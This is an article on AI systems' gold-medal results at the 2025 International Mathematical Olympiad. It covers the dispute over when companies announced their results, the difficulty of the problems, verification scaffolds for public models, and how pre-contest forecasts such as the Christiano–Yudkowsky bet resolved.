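The contest took place on Australia's Sunshine Coast, ten hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). California was seven hours behind UTC, so American reports put the Saturday ceremony on Friday night. All times in the table are in UTC.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, after about 07:00 | Students receive their medals at the closing ceremony |
| 19 July, about 08:00 | OpenAI announces its result |
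| 19 July, before 11:24 | Myers discusses the announcement with an IMO official at the closing party |
| 21 July | Google DeepMind announces its result |
| 28 July, about 22:00 | Harmonic announces its result |

The time of the ceremony is an estimate. Brown said OpenAI published its result at about 1 a.m. California time, and *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, puts the first announcement less than an hour after the students received their medals.

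### What the IMO asked companies to do

At the party, Myers spoke to Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general. With van Huffel's agreement, Myers wrote on the Lean forum that the Jury and coordinators generally thought it "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce results so close to the contest. The coordinators generally felt that companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony, so that attention stayed on the students. Myers had not been able to discuss this with Dolinar, and made clear that it was not a statement from the IMO's Board.

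Another, more practical reason to wait was that much of the IMO community spends the days after the contest travelling home and cannot easily answer journalists' questions, as Myers had pointed out in June. Relations with AI companies were also already strained. Automated programs collecting AI training data had apparently overloaded the system that coordinators used to enter scores, and the organisers had taken down the public scoreboard.

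Harmonic described a more definite request, saying before its announcement that the Board had asked it and the other participating companies to hold their results until 28 July. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's behaviour, gave the same date and wrote that the companies had agreed to it in meetings with IMO officials on 16 July.

Brown said that OpenAI had contacted a Board member once it knew its score, and that the member had asked it to wait until after the award ceremony. OpenAI did so, and Brown said that nobody had asked for a longer delay.

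These accounts are compatible if OpenAI never heard about the agreement with the other companies. Brown said the IMO had emailed about two months earlier to invite OpenAI to a test in Lean. He said OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, and that it did not know the IMO was arranging an ordinary-language test with Google. Myers's account in Meiburg's thread makes this plausible. At the start of the contest, the chief coordinator was still asking Myers about Lean versions of the problems, and it emerged only a few days later that all the companies wanted them in English. OpenAI may therefore have declined a Lean test that later became an ordinary-language test it would have wanted to join.

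This does not fully excuse OpenAI. Samin quoted someone involved in the arrangements who expected the IMO would have included OpenAI if it had asked in advance. OpenAI knew it was about to draw attention away from a contest for teenagers, and it announced its result as soon as the only restriction it knew of had ended. The IMO seems to have given different companies different instructions, and it did not respond to TechCrunch's request for comment.

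Google DeepMind did not wait the full week after the ceremony that the coordinators preferred either. It announced its result after two days, a week before the date that Harmonic gave. Hassabis said that the company had respected the Board's "original request" to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved, and that it now had permission to publish. The word "original" suggests that the Board relaxed its request, perhaps because OpenAI's announcement had made further delay seem pointless. Hassabis did not explain who gave permission, or whether the other companies received it too. *IMO 2025*, written by a grader, complained that competitors had "rushed" to follow the first announcement. Myers thanked Harmonic for waiting a reasonable time.

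Some versions of the story made OpenAI's conduct look worse than it was. Myers had written that OpenAI announced its result before the closing party, and in the same sentence that companies should wait a week after the closing ceremony. A post that circulated soon afterwards repeated the coordinators' complaint in almost the same words, but claimed that OpenAI had gone public before the closing ceremony. Its writer may have confused the two events. An announcement before the ceremony would have gone against the one request that OpenAI acknowledged. Brown said the announcement came after the ceremony, and so did the grader, who had no reason to protect OpenAI.

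Willison initially reported an unconfirmed rumour that Google DeepMind had its result ready but had to wait until Monday for its public relations staff to approve the announcement. The rumour was false, and he corrected it after Hassabis described the Board's request.

### Changes for 2026

The IMO made more formal arrangements for AI companies at the 2026 contest in Shanghai. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems only after the students took the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese technology company that reported full marks, said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

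These rules cover the time limit and human help, two of the conditions that the IMO could not vouch for in 2025. AFP does not explain how the organisers enforced the ban on human help when the models ran on the companies' own computers, or whether they limited computing power.

By then, OpenAI had become a Diamond sponsor of the IMO Association, according to the IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*. OpenAI offered a year of ChatGPT Pro to every gold medallist and the winners of the Maryam Mirzakhani award. The sponsorship gives the IMO a financial link to a company whose proofs its coordinators may be asked to mark, although there is no evidence that it has influenced any grading.

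## Outside comparisons, and forecasts before and after

To judge how fast AI is improving, researchers outside Google DeepMind compared Deep Think's score with what other systems could already do and with what forecasters had expected. The score looks like a fairly small step beyond those other systems, but it came sooner than many careful forecasters had thought likely.

### How hard the solved problems were

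In August 2025 Epoch AI argued that observers learned little from the result because the exam had almost no problems of difficulty between medium and extremely hard. Epoch judged difficulty using the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), Evan Chen's subjective ratings of how hard each problem is for strong students.

| Problem | Subject | MOHS rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 |
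| 2 | Geometry | 20 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 |

An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Chen rated five of the 2025 problems at 25 or below and the other at 50. Since 2000, when the ratings begin, only one other paper had five or more problems at 25 or below, and only two other problems had received a 50.

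AI systems had already solved problems with difficulty ratings between 25 and 50, a range missing from the 2025 IMO. In 2024 AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40, although it needed far longer than a contest session and Epoch AI called its proof "a long, tedious case-by-case analysis". In May 2025 Google announced that an earlier version of Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's USAMO. A system that solves everything rated up to 25 and fails at 50 could have its limit anywhere in between, so the 2025 IMO could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

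This argument is sound, but the ratings measure difficulty for people. Problem 1 was the easiest on the exam for students, yet no public model solved it in independent tests. The best public model solved problem 3, the hardest of the five. Deep Think's solution to problem 1 was therefore more of an advance than its rating of 5 suggests. Epoch AI guessed that the newer models had just needed more thinking time.

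### The gain in reliability

Epoch AI conceded "a real accomplishment" in reliability. The companies' systems had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

Solving five problems in the same contest is harder than it sounds. If a model solves each of the five 70% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will solve all five in only 17% of contests. A model that solves each one 95% of the time will solve all five in 77% of contests. Both models can solve the same problems, but only the second would usually score 35.

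This was arguably the important part of the result. Gadgil (2025), in *AI for Mathematics*, points out that a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of error in a long argument, so a person has to keep checking the work. Epoch AI noted that many other kinds of work resemble proofs in prose, in that nobody can verify them automatically but experts can recognise a good result. An OpenAI researcher said that the company's model could tell it had no correct answer to problem 6, which would be useful because people can rely more safely on a system that reports its failures.

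Mathematics may still be an unusually favourable case, because any valid proof can in principle be translated into Lean and checked by computer, unlike a business plan. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025) that because the companies had not explained their methods, there was "little reason to take on faith" that the methods would work on other kinds of problem.

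### What public models could do

*MathArena* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests models on new competitions as soon as the problems appear, before the solutions can enter training data. On the 2025 IMO, its testers gave the models a lot of help by having each model write 32 solutions for every answer and then judge them against each other in a knockout tournament. Human graders marked the winning solution. The testers did this four times per problem, so each model wrote 768 solutions across the six problems.

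Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with about 31%, or 13 points, below the bronze cutoff of 19. MathArena's verdict was "Not Even Bronze", to which the mathematician Gadgil added that the model was still "clearly smarter than me". In the best of its four attempts at each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5. The testers thought fairly minor logical faults kept those two attempts from full marks.

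Other researchers soon tried to remove such faults without retraining the model. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a scaffold, which is a program around a model that makes it try, check and revise its answers. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour above reaching an answer and tell it to report partial results if it cannot finish.
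2. The model reviews and improves its draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning per request and nearly always ran out on the first attempt, so this step gives it room to continue.
3. The same model, now instructed to act as a grader, lists every critical error and every gap in the justification.
4. The model can check this list for false alarms. It then revises the proof and sends it back to the grader.
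5. The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes the grader's check five times.

With this scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. With MathArena's method of choosing the best of 32 drafts, they had scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively.

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, covered only Gemini and included hints for particular problems. Traders on the prediction site Manifold, in *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, identified those problems as 1 and 2. The hints mattered because problem 1 was the one that no public model had solved. The general instructions that Huang and Yang published in October contain no such hints.

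Huang and Yang also checked the proofs themselves, and when Epoch AI wrote about the first version in August, nobody had independently verified them. They ran the scaffold repeatedly to get a solution, which a student cannot do. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its training data may have included the answers. Huang and Yang reply that this would also have raised its score without the scaffold, but partial recall of a solution might help more when the model has many chances to revise.

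The 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after Huang and Yang had released their code, provides better evidence. When MathArena ran the scaffold on it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model's score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%, and its rank among 434 human contestants rose from 92nd to 3rd. A public model in July 2025 evidently had much more mathematical ability than it showed without the scaffold's repeated checking. This supports Epoch AI's view that Deep Think's gold was an incremental step, and suggests that the step was mainly an improvement in reliability.

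### Forecasts made before the contest

The best-known forecast came from an argument in November 2021 between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. They bet reputation rather than money, and Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. For the contests from 2022 to 2025, he gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem and wrote "Maybe I'll go 8% on 'gets gold'". Yudkowsky had put his probability at "at least 16%" and later stood by a ">16% probability of the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

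Professional forecasters were even more doubtful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest that ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. They were asked when an AI would win IMO gold. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to what happened in July 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%.

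By 2025, expectations were much higher. Manifold's market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, stood at 45% shortly before the result. On Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, a contract that would pay a dollar if an AI won gold before 2026 cost about 30 cents.

In its preview of the contest, Epoch AI gave "a 70% chance to AlphaProof winning a gold medal overall", assuming Google released a result. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model, most likely Deep Think, would solve three problems, and a 5% chance that a language model would either find "a qualitatively creative solution" or solve problem 3 or 6.

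### How the forecasts resolved

Whether the July result counted depended on each question's rules about closed models and proofs in prose.

| Forecast | Probability or date | Closed models | Prose proofs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025, Christiano and Yudkowsky | 8% and at least 16% | Allowed | Allowed | Yes |
| Hardest problem by 2025, Christiano | 4% | Allowed | Allowed | No |
| Gold, Forecasting Research Institute | 2.3% and 8.6% | Counted | Counted | Yes |
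| AlphaProof gold in 2025, Epoch AI | 70% | Allowed | Not relevant | No AlphaProof score released |
| Language model solves three problems, Epoch AI | 60% | Allowed | Allowed | Yes, with five |
| Creative solution, or problem 3 or 6, Epoch AI | 5% | Allowed | Allowed | Yes, through problem 3 |

Christiano had clarified his terms on Manifold before the contest. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within four and a half hours for each day's problems. It could generate many proofs, but it had to choose one itself, and partial credit would not count. He expected companies to mark their own work and would accept their conclusion if it looked defensible, so OpenAI's result could settle the bet without official grading. According to a comment under his original post, he confirmed the market's "yes".

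His forecast about the hardest problem held up because he defined "hardest" carefully. He normally meant problem 6, but he would use problem 3 instead if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, so AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 that year would not have counted even if it had met the time limit. In 2025 the hardest problem was problem 6, which neither Deep Think nor OpenAI's model solved.

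Epoch AI's 5% forecast failed at least partly because its preview had treated problem 3 as one of the two hard problems, as it normally is, but the 2025 version was only of medium difficulty. Epoch AI found no sign of creative problem-solving in the companies' proofs.

Forecasts that required open software had different outcomes. Before the contest, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was April 2026. The question stayed open after July 2025, and a later Metaculus estimate was August 2026. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "no" because outsiders could not have run either company's model before the contest. Kalshi's rules named the IMO Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, a trading firm that sponsors an AI mathematics prize, as sources for the outcome. The Grand Challenge required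 Lean proofs and open-source software, so its committee had no reason to recognise Deep Think.

A low price on a market that required an open-source system could reflect doubt about AI's ability, or just doubt that a company would publish its code. Some forecasters anticipated this problem. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a 2023 bet that used most of Metaculus's conditions but allowed closed-source systems.

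### Why the news moved some people more than others

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which an event should change someone's beliefs:

```
new belief = old belief × (chance of the event if the belief is true
                           ÷ overall chance of the event)
```

Suppose two forecasters each give 5% to the view that AI is about to advance very rapidly. Both also think that, if this view is right, the chance of an IMO gold is 80%. They differ only in the overall chance they give to a gold, which is 8% for one and 70% for the other. When an AI gets gold, their belief in rapid progress changes as follows:

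```
8% forecaster:    0.05 × 0.80 ÷ 0.08 = 0.50
70% forecaster:   0.05 × 0.80 ÷ 0.70 = 0.057
```

A forecaster who gave a gold an 8% chance raises their probability of rapid AI progress from 5% to 50%. One who gave it a 70% chance goes from 5% only to just below 6%, because they expected a gold even if AI advanced at an ordinary pace.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, because powerful AI would look technically possible sooner. He would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt acceleration in AI, from 30% to perhaps 50%. Someone who gave gold a 70% chance could not consistently make the first change, because even if transformative AI by 2040 guaranteed a gold, 25% could rise only to 0.25 ÷ 0.70, or about 36%. Christiano added that his update would be "somewhat more limited" if an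 AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

Yudkowsky had given the event a 16% probability and Christiano 8%, so by the same theorem, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much on this kind of question. If no AI had won gold, that person should have trusted Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92 ÷ 84). Christiano thought an adjustment smaller than doubling would also be reasonable, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the IMO.

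Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's project, had also been pessimistic. In 2021 his doctoral adviser asked him to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. He predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems much easier than the IMO's, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's preview, said he had not expected language models to get this good at proofs so soon, but that overall the result did not surprise him much.

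Most of the change in forecasts of when an AI would win gold came before the 2025 result. According to a tally that circulated afterward, the median predicted date was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. The gold is weak evidence about whom to believe on bigger questions. Across the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

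### The cautions of July 2025 and what followed

AI systems did not solve the hardest problem at the 2025 IMO. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each reported a perfect score, which includes the hardest problem, according to AFP. That year's exam was difficult, and only seven of the 666 students had perfect scores, according to AFP's story on NDTV. Epoch AI's preview had said "Maybe next year" about language models solving such problems, and this was right.

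Research mathematics was a harder test, and several experts had warned against expecting too much from a contest score. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called an AI gold "immensely impressive", but he asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered, "Obviously not." The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Litt noted that contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought AI still had trouble with long-term planning and consistency, among other things.

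Litt wrote that some or all of these obstacles might be overcome soon, or might have been already. He still thought people should be cautious about reading too much into recent progress, however amazing it was.

Kevin Buzzard did not accept that solving IMO problems was enough to make a machine useful to research mathematicians. He recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. He wrote that it was "a big open question right now" whether AI could progress from school techniques to modern research ideas.

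Public models were already helping with some research in July 2025. When Gadgil asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about a conjecture from his work with a student, it produced a counterexample that contained errors. After he pointed one out, it produced a correct and illuminating counterexample. Litt had also found the latest public models "genuinely useful for some math research tasks". These models could not win an IMO bronze, which supports Buzzard's view that contest scores and research use are different things, although in this case the models were useful in research before they did well in the contest.

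Before the contest, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted that AI would produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Marcus and Davis, the most dismissive commentators, called this "pure fantasy" and noted that AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. They were more careful about whether the IMO result mattered for research, writing that "only time will tell".

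AI's limited record of proving theorems was weak support for a word as strong as "fantasy". In February 2022, Christiano saw almost no trend in AI theorem-proving to extrapolate from, yet AI reached a gold-medal score at the IMO within four years.
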